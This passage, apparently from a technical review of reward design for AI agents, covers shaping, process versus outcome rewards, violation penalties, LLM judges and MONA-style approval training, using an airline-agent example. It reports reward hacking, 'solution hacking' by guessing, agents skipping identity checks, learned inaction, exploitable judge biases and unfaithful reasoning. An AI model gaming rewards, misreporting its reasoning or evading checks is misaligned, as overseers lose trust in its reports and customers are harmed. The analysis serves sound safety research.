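| Verifies a caller who struggles to remember her email, finds a flight, rebooks | 0.5 → 0.4 → 0.8 → 1.0 | −0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 |

This is an example of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. The potential, Φ, can be any function of the situation. Adding changes in Φ to the task's reward leaves the best policies the same but can help the agent find them sooner, so it belongs to the "bread crumbs" role of reward.

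A designer can't avoid this by raising the potential by 0.2 once the agent has verified the caller. If every successful run still ends at a potential of 1.0, the later steps earn 0.2 less in total, which cancels the increase. If the extra 0.2 remains at the end, verified runs earn a total of 0.7 and unverified runs earn 0.5. The reward then depends on the process, but only because the designer has decided that a verified rebooking is worth more than an unverified one, a judgement that can't be derived from counting successful continuations.

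Rewarding each step by its advantage has a similar effect. When customers behave unpredictably, two runs with the same result can earn different total rewards, because an action's advantage excludes any luck that follows it. But *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* shows that these differences cancel out on average, since a policy's average total of advantages equals its average outcome reward minus that of a fixed reference policy.

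Rewarding the chance of success after each step, rather than the change in it, can encourage an agent to add useless steps. Suppose the reward after each step equals the current chance of success. An agent that finds a flight and then rebooks it earns 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8. If it also makes three remarks about the weather before rebooking, each leaving the chance at 0.8, it earns 4.2. Both runs have the same result, but the one that wastes the customer's time gets the higher reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that there are tasks in which the best policy under such a reward loses at least a third of the maximum possible outcome reward. *Math-Shepherd* also gives a score after each step, and its gains show that the problem need not be serious in practice.

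Steps are harder to label this way when an agent acts in the world. Developers can easily repeat the rest of a written proof eight times, but they can't have an agent send the same email eight times to see what happens. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether an agent's action was correct, so developers estimate this from the eventual outcome.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get step scores without repeating anything. They compare a model after reinforcement learning, π, with the version before it, π₀:

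A(s, a) = β · log (π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

The constant β reflects how strongly training kept the model close to its earlier version. An action scores about 0.69β if training doubled its probability and about −0.69β if training halved it. Oh and colleagues prove that the score equals the action's advantage when training has found the best policy under that constraint. In tests that included airline tasks, using the score to choose among eight attempts worked better than using reward models built for the purpose.

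The score reflects whatever the earlier training rewarded. If that training rewarded only rebooking flights and made identity checks rarer, an identity check will get a negative score. An airline that used the score to monitor its agents would then get warnings about the agents that check identity.

### How much data outcomes and steps require

Even if steps serve only to help an agent reach the result, rewarding them might let it learn from fewer examples. The main theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* puts an upper limit on this benefit. It compares a set of recorded runs in which every step has its own reward with a set in which each run has only the total of those rewards.

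The proof recovers step rewards from the totals. Suppose an agent can open a call in two ways and close it in two ways, and both openings lead to the same situation. The four combinations have these totals:

| | Closing 1 | Closing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Opening 2 | 7 | 5 |

Opening 1 must be worth 3 more than opening 2, and closing 1 must be worth 2 more than closing 2, although nobody graded the openings or closings separately. In general, the method looks for the reward function *r* whose sums fit the recorded totals *R* best:

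minimise Σ over runs of (Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − R)²

One might expect large errors in different steps to cancel out and go unnoticed. But when many runs pass through the same situation and then separate, errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. With *n* recorded runs of *H* steps, the error in a new policy's estimated value is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. *C* measures how much more often the new policy takes some action in some situation than the policy that produced the data does.

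*C* concerns single steps. If a new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 actions, it can be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to produce a particular run. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals might require an amount of data proportional to that million. The theorem replaces the million with the largest ratio for any single step, which is often much smaller, and a factor that grows only polynomially with the length of the run.

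This helps less with language models. If the situation is the whole transcript so far, the last situation contains nearly the entire run, and *C* can be as large as the ratio for whole runs. The paper includes this caveat. Step rewards have the same problem, so totals are still not much worse, but the guarantee is weak for both.

The theorem also covers only data that someone has already collected. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that collect their own data as they learn. They found an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals in a broad class of tasks. But they constructed a two-step task in which the number of attempts needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a separate reward for each step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number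 of features. Step rewards can therefore be essential for learning a task, even when the designer cares only about the total.

Neither result makes it possible to recover a preference that the total leaves out. In the theorem, the "outcome" is the sum of all the step rewards, whatever they are for. If a grader reads a whole call and includes 0.2 for the identity check in one final mark, enough varied calls can reveal how much the check is worth. If the mark counts only the rebooking, no amount of data will show this. The theorem is therefore an argument against paying for a mark on every step, not against rewarding how the task is performed.

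### Right answers from current models

Much recent training for reasoning relies on results that a program can check. Wu describes the rewards for DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, as fixed rules for accuracy and format. These rules check the answer and the layout of the response, but not whether the reasoning is sound. Oh and colleagues reported in 2026 that researchers have studied process reward models mostly in mathematics and seldom for agents. The companies with the strongest models do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much they grade steps.

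*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models take shortcuts on science problems. It defines "solution hacking" as reaching the right answer by replacing an essential step with a guess, a search or something similar, without a valid derivation. A method that differs from the reference solution is not a hack if experts would accept it. Trying every possible case is acceptable if the solver shows that it has covered them all, but stopping at the first case that fits counts as a hack.

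Three language models judged the solutions by majority vote, and no model judged its own work. They flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems as hacks, compared with 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. These shares include solutions with wrong answers, because the judges did not know which answers were right. Among solutions with right answers to the competition and exam problems, the share of hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

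To test the judges, 21 experts labelled 300 solutions, one expert to each. The judges agreed with the experts about 75% of the time, missing 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures for hacking are lower bounds. The judges did undercount hacks in the solutions the experts labelled, about 35% of which were hacks. But if the same error rates applied to a model that hacked less than about 30% of the time, the judges would overcount, because false alarms would outnumber misses. The error rates must vary, since the judges flagged so few easy solutions. Even so, the figures for models that seldom hack could be too high.

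Some of these hacks are also good ways to get an answer. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer. An examiner has reason to mark the solution down, but it works for someone who just needs the primes. Penalising it in training would teach the model to avoid an efficient and reliable method.

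Ren and colleagues also told models to derive their answers properly or admit that they couldn't. Under the strictest instruction, the share of hacks fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and right answers without a hack fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. So about two fifths of the lost right answers had been properly derived, and the rest had relied on hacks.

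The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show that training on final answers causes hacking. Newer GPT and Gemini models hacked less than their predecessors. Claude Opus improved over three versions, but then its hacking rate rose from 20.4% in version 4.7 to 35.2% in version 4.8.

How much a wrong step matters depends on where it occurs. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an example in which a model uses the wrong number in one step but later multiplies the result by zero, so the error doesn't change the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In eight, the model had corrected the error or made it while exploring an idea. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.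 A process reward that treated all 24 alike would mostly penalize harmless mistakes and might discourage models from trying an idea and correcting it.

Wrong reasoning does more harm when people will apply the result elsewhere. The position paper *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes coding agents that tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts by the main model and 4 of 8 by two other models, the result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when conditions changed. The samples are small, but a physicist who relied on such a result in a new experiment would be misled. Testing results under several conditions would expose many of these cases without grading the agent's steps.

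Step grading also has a limit that better labels can't remove. The grader reads only what the model writes, which may not match how the model found its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found that the model internally combined calculation with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. A process reward model would have given that explanation full marks, even though it didn't match what the model had done.

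## Combining a reward for success with penalties for conduct

An agent's actions leave a record that is harder to fake than its written reasoning, which may not match how it found its answer. A program can check, for example, whether an airline's agent looked up a caller's details before changing her booking. Training then needs to combine this score for conduct with the score for success. Developers can subtract a penalty for each violation, give no reward to a run that breaks a rule, or set a limit on violations and adjust the penalty during training until the agent stays within it.

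### Sums and gates

Let O be 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let C be the number of violations in it. A weighted sum gives

R = O − λC

and a gate gives

R = O if C = 0, and R = 0 otherwise

Under a gate, like the "both required" score for the four flight calls, an agent that can't complete a rebooking gains nothing by verifying the caller, but under a weighted sum it still scores higher for doing so. A weighted sum also distinguishes an agent that breaks one rule from an agent that breaks five, whereas under a gate, breaking more rules after the first doesn't lower the score. Gates suit rules that an agent should never break, even to complete the task. Testers often use them, as Cao and colleagues did in their audit of customer-service agents. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes a benchmark for agents that operate a phone. An agent fails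 if it goes past a decision about money or private data without handing control back to the user, even if it seems to have completed the task.

Training can combine a gate with a sum. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained an agent to answer questions by searching the web for text and images. A judge model gives the answer a score *a* between 0 and 1, and the reward is

R = 0 if the agent called more than one tool in any round

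R = max(0, a + b − p) otherwise

The penalty *p* increases by 0.1 for each of four behaviors: repeating a search, repeating stock phrases, using up the text allowance without acting, and giving up after fewer than three tool calls. Only the penalty for repeated searches applies to successful runs. The bonus *b* is 0.1 for a fully correct answer that the agent reached without the software forcing it to use a tool.

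Without the floor at zero, a wholly wrong answer with one bad habit would score −0.1, while a run that broke the one-tool rule would score 0. An agent that expected to fail could then score higher by breaking the rule. The floor prevents this, but it also cancels the penalties for bad habits when an answer is wholly wrong. Most of the penalties therefore matter only when the judge has given an answer partial credit.

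### The price of a violation

A penalty works only if it exceeds what the agent gains by breaking the rule. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of calls when it verifies callers and in 90% when it doesn't. If success is worth 1 and the penalty is *p*, the agent's average reward is 0.7 when it verifies callers and 0.9 − *p* when it doesn't. The agent will therefore learn to skip verification unless *p* is greater than 0.2.

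If the grader catches only half of the violations, skipping costs *p*/2 on average, so the penalty has to exceed 0.4. If the grader also wrongly flags 10% of the calls that did include the check, it has to exceed 0.5. In general, the condition is

p > Δ / (q − f)

where Δ is the gain in success from breaking the rule, *q* is the share of violations the grader catches, and *f* is the share of clean runs it wrongly flags. If it flags clean runs as often as violations, no penalty is large enough.

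The average gain from skipping an identity check can be misleading, because an agent may know which calls it would gain from. Suppose skipping the check raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the whole increase comes from callers who can't pass it. Skipping turns a certain failure into a success with these callers, so an agent that recognises them gains 1 each time. A penalty of 0.3 would teach this agent to verify everyone except the callers who can't prove who they are, and any impostors would be among those it didn't verify. The penalty would have to exceed 1 to deter the agent, or 2 if the grader caught only half of the violations.

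A gate has the same weakness. When a caller can't pass the check, following the rule earns nothing, so the agent gains by skipping the check if the grader ever misses a violation. If the agent treats all callers alike, however, a gate works even with a mediocre grader. Checking earns more than skipping once the grader catches more than about 22% of violations, because 0.9 × 0.78 is about 0.7.

### Letting training set the penalty

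Developers often don't know how much success a rule will cost. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them choose a tolerable number of violations, *d*, instead of a penalty. The goal is then to

maximise E[O] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E means the average over the agent's runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a method called Lagrangian relaxation as often the most practical way to do this. Training subtracts a penalty λ for each violation, as in the weighted sum, but updates λ as it goes along:

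λ ← max(0, λ + α(C̄ − d))

C̄ is the average number of violations in recent runs, and α is the step size. The penalty rises while C̄ is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the airline tolerates skipped checks in 2% of calls, α is 0.5, and the agent begins with no penalty and skips half its checks. The first update raises λ to 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.02) = 0.24. This is above the break-even penalty of 0.2, so the agent learns to verify callers. If it stops skipping checks entirely, each later update lowers λ by 0.01. After five updates, λ is 0.19 and the agent again gets more reward by skipping checks. The penalty therefore moves above and below the break-even value, which the developers would otherwise have had to work out.

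If the grader catches only half of the violations, λ will settle around 0.4 even if no one knows the detection rate. But the limit applies only to the violations the grader catches, so a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%. If the limit is zero, λ can never fall, so if the grader sometimes flags clean runs, the penalty keeps growing until the agent does best by avoiding any action that might be flagged.

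In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied this method to language models as Safe RLHF, which learns one score for how good an answer is and another for how harmful it is. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same objective. For each batch of answers, it estimates the average harm, adjusts the multiplier, and trains the model on the reward minus the multiplier times the harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses people's preferences to learn what counts as a violation.

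Developers can also write the rules in a formal language. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events, as in "no rebooking before verification". Each rule has its own limit and multiplier. Separate multipliers suit an airline, because requiring a scripted greeting barely lowers the success rate and needs only a small penalty, while requiring an identity check needs a larger one.

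*SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, argues against fixed penalties because training can still favour a run that goes well past the limit if its reward is high enough. The usual constraint, however, limits only the average violation, so many safe actions can offset a few dangerous ones. A limit that holds in every situation needs a separate multiplier, or penalty weight, for each. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning these multipliers in the standard way makes training oscillate severely. It adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation and trains the multipliers towards a more stable target. In its experiments, this improved both safety and reward.

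### When every run gets the same result

*RLVP*, published in July 2026 by Bojie Li of Pine AI and Noah Shi of the University of Washington, penalizes agents for breaking outcome-neutral rules. Li and Shi have in mind agents that make phone calls for people. These agents should call only during business hours and complete a bank's authentication, even though breaking these rules often makes them look more successful.

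A program checks each action against the situation just before it. Training applies a penalty to the words that make up the action if it breaks a rule, and a credit if it fulfils a duty. The reward for success still applies to the whole run.

Penalties also provide something to learn from when success doesn't. GRPO and other group-relative methods compare each attempt at a task with the group's average, so if all attempts fail, the agent learns nothing. The same happens when all attempts succeed. Li and Shi express this through the variance of the rewards in a group. If R = O + βΦ, where Φ is a score for conduct and β is its weight, then

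Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every run has the same result, Var(O) and the covariance are zero, so any learning has to come from differences in conduct. The paper gives an example of four attempts to fix the same bug, all of which fail a hidden test. With illustrative numbers and β = 0.2, the calculation might look like this:

| Attempt | Conduct | Φ | Advantage from success alone | Advantage with conduct |
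|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the available tests | 1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 2 | Uses a destructive command | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of Φ is 0.5, so the variance of the reward is 0.2² × 0.5 = 0.02. Training can now encourage running tests and discourage destructive commands, even though no attempt fixed the bug.

The covariance matters when breaking a rule helps the agent succeed. Suppose two calls include the identity check and fail, while two skip it and succeed. If the check is worth as much as success, all four calls score 1, and the agent again learns nothing. Even when scores vary, the agent may not learn anything useful, because a bad rule can separate runs as clearly as a good one.

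GRPO usually divides each run's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation, which can change how much a violation counts. If all four runs in a group succeed and one skips the check, that run gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, whether the penalty was 0.5 or 0.02. Tai and colleagues leave out the division so that small errors by their judge don't turn into large updates. *RLVP* and *SafeDojo* normalise success and conduct separately, which keeps either from dominating the other. The weight between them then no longer gives the size of the penalty relative to the reward for success, so the break-even calculation is only a rough guide.

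### What the penalties changed

Li and Shi first used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules included reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on success solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every run. Agents trained with the full method broke no rules in almost all runs, and their success rate stayed high. This held for models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers repeated this training three times or five.

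They also used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent types real commands into an isolated computer system. The penalty applied to destructive actions, such as deleting a whole directory or a database. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters five times under each reward, with these average results:

| | Success only | Success and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
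| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per run | about 4 | about 13 |

The fall in violations is much larger than the variation between repeats, and the agent didn't achieve it by doing less. The penalty's effect on success is much less clear. The difference is only 2.5 percentage points, but with five noisy repeats the uncertainty is about 10 points in either direction. The penalty could have halved the success rate without the experiment detecting it. A model that solves about a tenth of its tasks also has few successes to lose, so the result doesn't show how much the rule would lower a capable agent's success rate.

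In a test on software repair, an 8-billion-parameter model fixed essentially none of the bugs, whether it was trained on success alone or also rewarded for conduct. With training on success alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per run. With rewards for conduct, it took 6.5 in one repeat and 11.4 in the other. Part of the rise is unsurprising because the training directly rewarded running tests and editing files. But the model also made fewer untested edits and repeated failed commands less often.

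Li and Shi also rewarded progress towards the result. In theorem proving, where a program can count the goals still to prove, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 rounds of training, compared with 7.0 when only success was rewarded. In software repair, they considered measuring progress by the share of hidden tests passed, but none of 156 runs passed any, so this reward would have taught the agent nothing. An early theorem-proving run had suggested a 2.4-fold speed-up, but the effect reversed when they repeated it, so single runs of this kind deserve little trust.

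The study is good evidence that a penalty can teach a model a rule that it doesn't learn from a reward for success alone. But the tasks were substitutes for the live phone calls that interest the authors, the largest model had 30 billion parameters, and people wrote the rules by hand. Li also works for a company that sells agents of this kind. A trial with a capable agent and real callers would be a much stronger test.

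### Why agents stop acting

An agent is most likely to learn inaction when training uses only penalties, because doing nothing then scores best. Li and Shi tested this with theorem proving, where they penalised every failed proof step and gave no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to almost zero in all three repeats. When they added a reward for progress, success still collapsed in two of three repeats but reached 100% in the third. The agent kept working in every repeat under three reward schemes that had no penalties.

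A reward for success doesn't always prevent penalties from teaching an agent to do nothing. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and an inexperienced agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts but loses an average of 0.06 in penalties per attempt. Trying earns an average of 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, while doing nothing earns 0. With practice, the agent might succeed half the time and gain far more than it lost, but it gets no practice once it stops trying.

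Rewarding good conduct as well as penalising bad conduct makes an agent less likely to learn to avoid penalties by doing nothing. If an airline only penalises changing a booking without verifying the caller's identity, an agent that ignores the caller gets the same score as one that verifies her identity and then finds no available seat. Rewarding the identity check gives the second agent a higher score.

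From these results, Li and Shi derive four rules for designing penalties:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, not a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- Keep the reward for success as the main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the right action.
- Make sure the agent sometimes takes the right action during training and can't earn the credit by faking it.

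Rewards can only reinforce actions that the agent tries, as an experiment with protected files shows. To change a file, the agent first had to read an access list and request permission. If it didn't, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The agent never read the list, even when instructed to, so a reward for reading it had no effect. Every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to succeed every time on new examples.

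The full method also phases out the penalties and credits once the agent follows the rules reliably. This is risky when following a rule lowers the success rate. If skipping the identity check raises success from 70% to 90%, skipping it again earns more reward on average as soon as the penalty falls below 0.2. An airline would need to keep the penalty throughout training.

Developers don't need penalties for some rules, because a program that can recognise a violation before it happens can usually block it. On vivo's training phones, a safety system blocks actions involving private data, money or prohibited content, and the company uses the same system in its product. An airline could likewise make its booking software refuse any change until the agent has verified the caller. The agent would then have to verify the caller to succeed, so an outcome-based reward could teach it to do so, provided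 it sometimes tried verification. Penalties are more useful for conduct that is undesirable but sometimes justified, such as phoning a customer again.

Rules are less useful when the hard part is understanding what someone wants. Training with the airline's own rules, such as not changing a basic-economy booking, raised the agent's score from 0.10 to 0.35 on the airline tasks where generic rules had caused inaction. Training on success alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. The airline's rules specified which changes were forbidden, but not which of the permitted changes the customer wanted.

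### Grading conduct with a rubric

Developers can ask another language model to judge conduct that no simple rule can detect. They usually give it a rubric, a list of qualities to look for. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Orchard* to train an agent that fixes bugs. Their judge reads the whole run and scores it from 0 to 1 on each of seven qualities. The process score is a weighted average of these scores.

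One of the qualities is the fix itself, with a weight of 0.15. The other six concern how the agent checked its work, such as whether its tests reproduced the bug and whether it took failures seriously, with the largest weight on the relevance of its tests. An agent that found a perfect fix without checking it could score as little as 0.15, so this score makes sense only alongside a reward for success.

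The judge can consult the official tests and the human fix, but only to assess whether the agent's own tests were relevant and thorough. It must not mark the agent down for choosing a different solution. Error messages alone don't lower the score, because a careful programmer sees many while looking for a bug. The agent loses points if it ignores a failure or submits its work despite one.

On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that METR also used, the original model solved 61.4% and the agent trained with the process score solved 69.7%. At least some of this gain came from other improvements to the training. An agent trained with a reward for success and guidance from a stronger model, but no process score, solved 69.3%. The two trained agents differed by only two problems out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

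The average process score also rose to 0.76 during training. This shows that the agent learned to get higher scores from the judge, but a person would have to inspect the agent's tests to know whether they had improved. If a developer values careful checking for its own sake, that inspection matters more than the number of problems solved.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* combines progress and efficiency in one formula. For a phone task, a judge model counts the necessary sub-goals, N, and how many of them the agent reached, D. If the agent took T steps, its reward is

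R = 0.5 · D/N + 0.5 · N/T

The second half should discourage detours. However, the formula as printed has no upper limit on N/T and doesn't require the agent to complete the task. An agent that quits after one step can therefore earn more than one that does everything right. Here are the rewards for a task with four necessary sub-goals, with two possible corrections:

| Run | Sub-goals reached | Steps | As printed | N/T capped at 1 | N/T counted only on completion |
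|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Success with detours | 4 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half the task | 2 | 16 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Immediate quitting | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

A cap removes the worst error, but quitting still earns more than completing half the task. Counting efficiency only after the agent completes the task ranks the runs sensibly.

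The judge also rates each step as necessary, useless or harmful, but these ratings wouldn't discourage quitting. Training subtracts the run's average rating from each step's rating, so the adjusted ratings always average zero. They can favour one step over another in the same run, but they can't make a productive run score higher than a short failure.

In practice, training on live devices raised success from 74.9% to 82.0% on vivo's basic benchmark, so the agent evidently didn't learn to quit. The developers may have used a safeguard that the printed formula omits. The agent may also have seldom tried quitting early, since it already completed most tasks before this training. Training also penalised it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

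### What judges reward by mistake

A judge model can reward an agent for doing too much, just as an efficiency formula can reward it for doing too little. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests how well models judge whole runs. The judges see two runs at the same task and choose the better one. The benchmark has 1,171 pairs. The best judge averaged about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

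When the available tools were irrelevant to a question, judges often marked down direct answers and preferred runs with unnecessary tool calls. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias" and warn that an agent could exploit it by making unnecessary calls, but they don't measure how often the bias occurred. On the part of the benchmark with irrelevant or missing tools, accuracy ranged from about 50% to 76%.

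Judges made other mistakes that could teach an agent bad habits. They tended to reward an agent for trying again after an error, even when it only repeated the call that had failed. Some preferred a refusal that cited missing tools to one that explained why the request was unsafe. If a customer changed her request halfway through, weaker judges might favour the agent that completed the original plan. Judges could overlook a safety violation at the end of a long conversation that had gone well until then. When the material exceeded about 32,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, several judges did worse than chance.

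The correct choices in this benchmark came mainly from other AI judges. To validate them, two people compared 291 of the pairs. They agreed well with each other, which shows that the questions had fairly clear answers but not that the AI judges had found them. The benchmark tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, and Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent against these judges. The results are evidence that conduct scores have weaknesses an agent could exploit, but they don't measure how quickly an agent would find them.

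*RLVP* trained agents against a judge, using the same model as both agent and judge. On simulated consumer-service tasks, the judge caught every violation that a program caught, and only about 6% of its flags were wrong. Yet agents trained with the judge's penalties averaged 0.94 violations per run and solved no tasks. Agents trained with the program's penalties averaged 0.38 violations per run and had an average success rate of 33%.

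The researchers blame the judge's false alarms, since a fixed copy of the judge failed in the same way. But it isn't obvious why so few errors would ruin training, and the experiment had only three repeats. The spread in the program's success rate matches what one complete success and two failures would produce. The result is a reason for caution, but weak evidence that rules always train better than judges.

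A judge can be useful for finding problems even if it is a poor source of reward. On the airline tasks, the same kind of judge predicted failures much better than the handwritten rules did, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23. F1 combines the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But when the agent was trained with this judge's verdicts as the reward, its task score fell from 0.01 to zero.

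How developers question a judge also affects what an agent learns. In vivo's first procedure, a judge assessed each run once and counted it as a success if it met any one of several conditions. The revised procedure split success into separate conditions that all had to hold, tied each condition to a particular screen, and judged every run five times. With the same reward formula, success on vivo's harder benchmark rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. Because the developers changed the conditions and the number of judgements together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

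## Rewarding actions by approval instead of by their results

A penalty for breaking a rule deters only misconduct that the grader can recognise. An agent that learns from results may find a method that nobody thought to forbid and that looks fine in the transcript. Some researchers therefore propose a stricter form of process-sensitive reward. An overseer, either a person or a trusted model, rewards each action for how good it seems in advance, regardless of its later results.

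Training on results discouraged the airline's identity check because the check made some calls fail. An overseer who decides in advance whether the agent should verify a caller will say yes, and calls that fail later don't count against the check. Rewarding approval also removes an incentive for the agent to act early in a call to get a good rating at the end. If customers rate each call when it ends, an agent trained on those ratings might learn to promise refunds that the airline will never pay. An overseer who reads the promise can refuse to approve it. Even if she sees nothing wrong with it, a five-star rating afterward doesn't increase the agent's reward for making it.

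### The 2022 argument

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this approach in a 2022 essay for Ought. They point out that people often trust work without having seen results from similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can explain how they dated the surrounding sediment.

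For some tasks, results arrive too late to train on. Developers would have to wait thirty years to reward an AI system for correctly predicting a policy's effects over that period. Results come quickly when the task is to keep people watching videos or to persuade them in a short conversation, so training on results will improve those skills first. Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer to break a long task into short steps that people can judge. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, list the relevant studies, discard those with a high risk of bias and combine the rest.

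They also argue that a capable system will eventually game any measure of results. If the easiest way to get a high score is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, training will sooner or later teach the system to do that. If the system isn't rewarded for results, it has no such measure to game.

Ought concedes that training on results can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure. A company that builds a system from separate, understandable parts will be tempted to train all the parts together on the final score, and then no part makes sense by itself. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole have already replaced more structured ones.

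Stuhlmüller and Byun say that almost none of this is new. They give most of the credit to Paul Christiano, who led the backflip study, and Jonathan Uesato, who led the DeepMind study of word problems. In 2014, Christiano proposed an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. He expected such an agent's failures to be mild. If its overseer was careless, its work would be careless too, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem.

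### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a training method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) · r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over all later steps j

The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the reward the agent can expect from later steps, weighted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Because of the second term, a good final result reinforces the actions that led to it.

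A myopic agent maximises only the first term, r(sᵢ, aᵢ). It never learns to look up the available seats before offering one, unless the lookup earns a reward of its own. MONA supplies that reward by adding the overseer's approval, so the agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

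Developers can do this by splitting each recorded run into single steps and training on each step as if it were a complete run. The final reward then trains only the final step.

Approval must not depend on what the agent's action actually caused. This excludes automatic labels that score a step by how many continuations from it succeed. Within that limit, the overseer can evaluate an action as thoroughly as she likes, for example by asking the agent to explain its plan or commissioning a research project on the likely effects. Chatbot training in which people rate single replies is close to MONA. Ought wanted people to understand the parts of a system and how they fit together, but MONA places no limit on how the model thinks within a step.

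Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discuss the method further in a 2025 blog post, and in the comments Shah separates two choices that are easy to confuse. Developers choose what each reward depends on and whether later rewards train earlier steps. They can grade every step of a run and still let the final result affect how all the steps are trained. In MONA's main experiments, both agents received the same rewards, so only the second choice differed.

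### What the agent gains by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, to work out what each kind of training encourages an agent to control. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more by controlling it directly. For a single decision, this requires a path of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the decision. In ordinary training, such a path runs through the whole task:

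action → immediate result → later situations → later rewards

The theorem states that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval. It can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

The theorem describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the trained model aims for. A model might pick up long-term aims in some other way, or reach a harmful result through steps that each look good. Looking further ahead also doesn't always raise the total reward. The paper constructs a small task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. This is one reason the researchers can't prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of reward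 hack.

They also prove two results about performance. If the approval equals the future reward that a perfect agent would expect, MONA learns the best possible policy. If it equals the future reward that some expert would expect, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would leave the expert best placed if she took over afterwards. An airline's best employee could therefore train an agent that outperforms her. Both proofs assume exact estimates, which no real overseer would give.

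### Writing tests and then passing them

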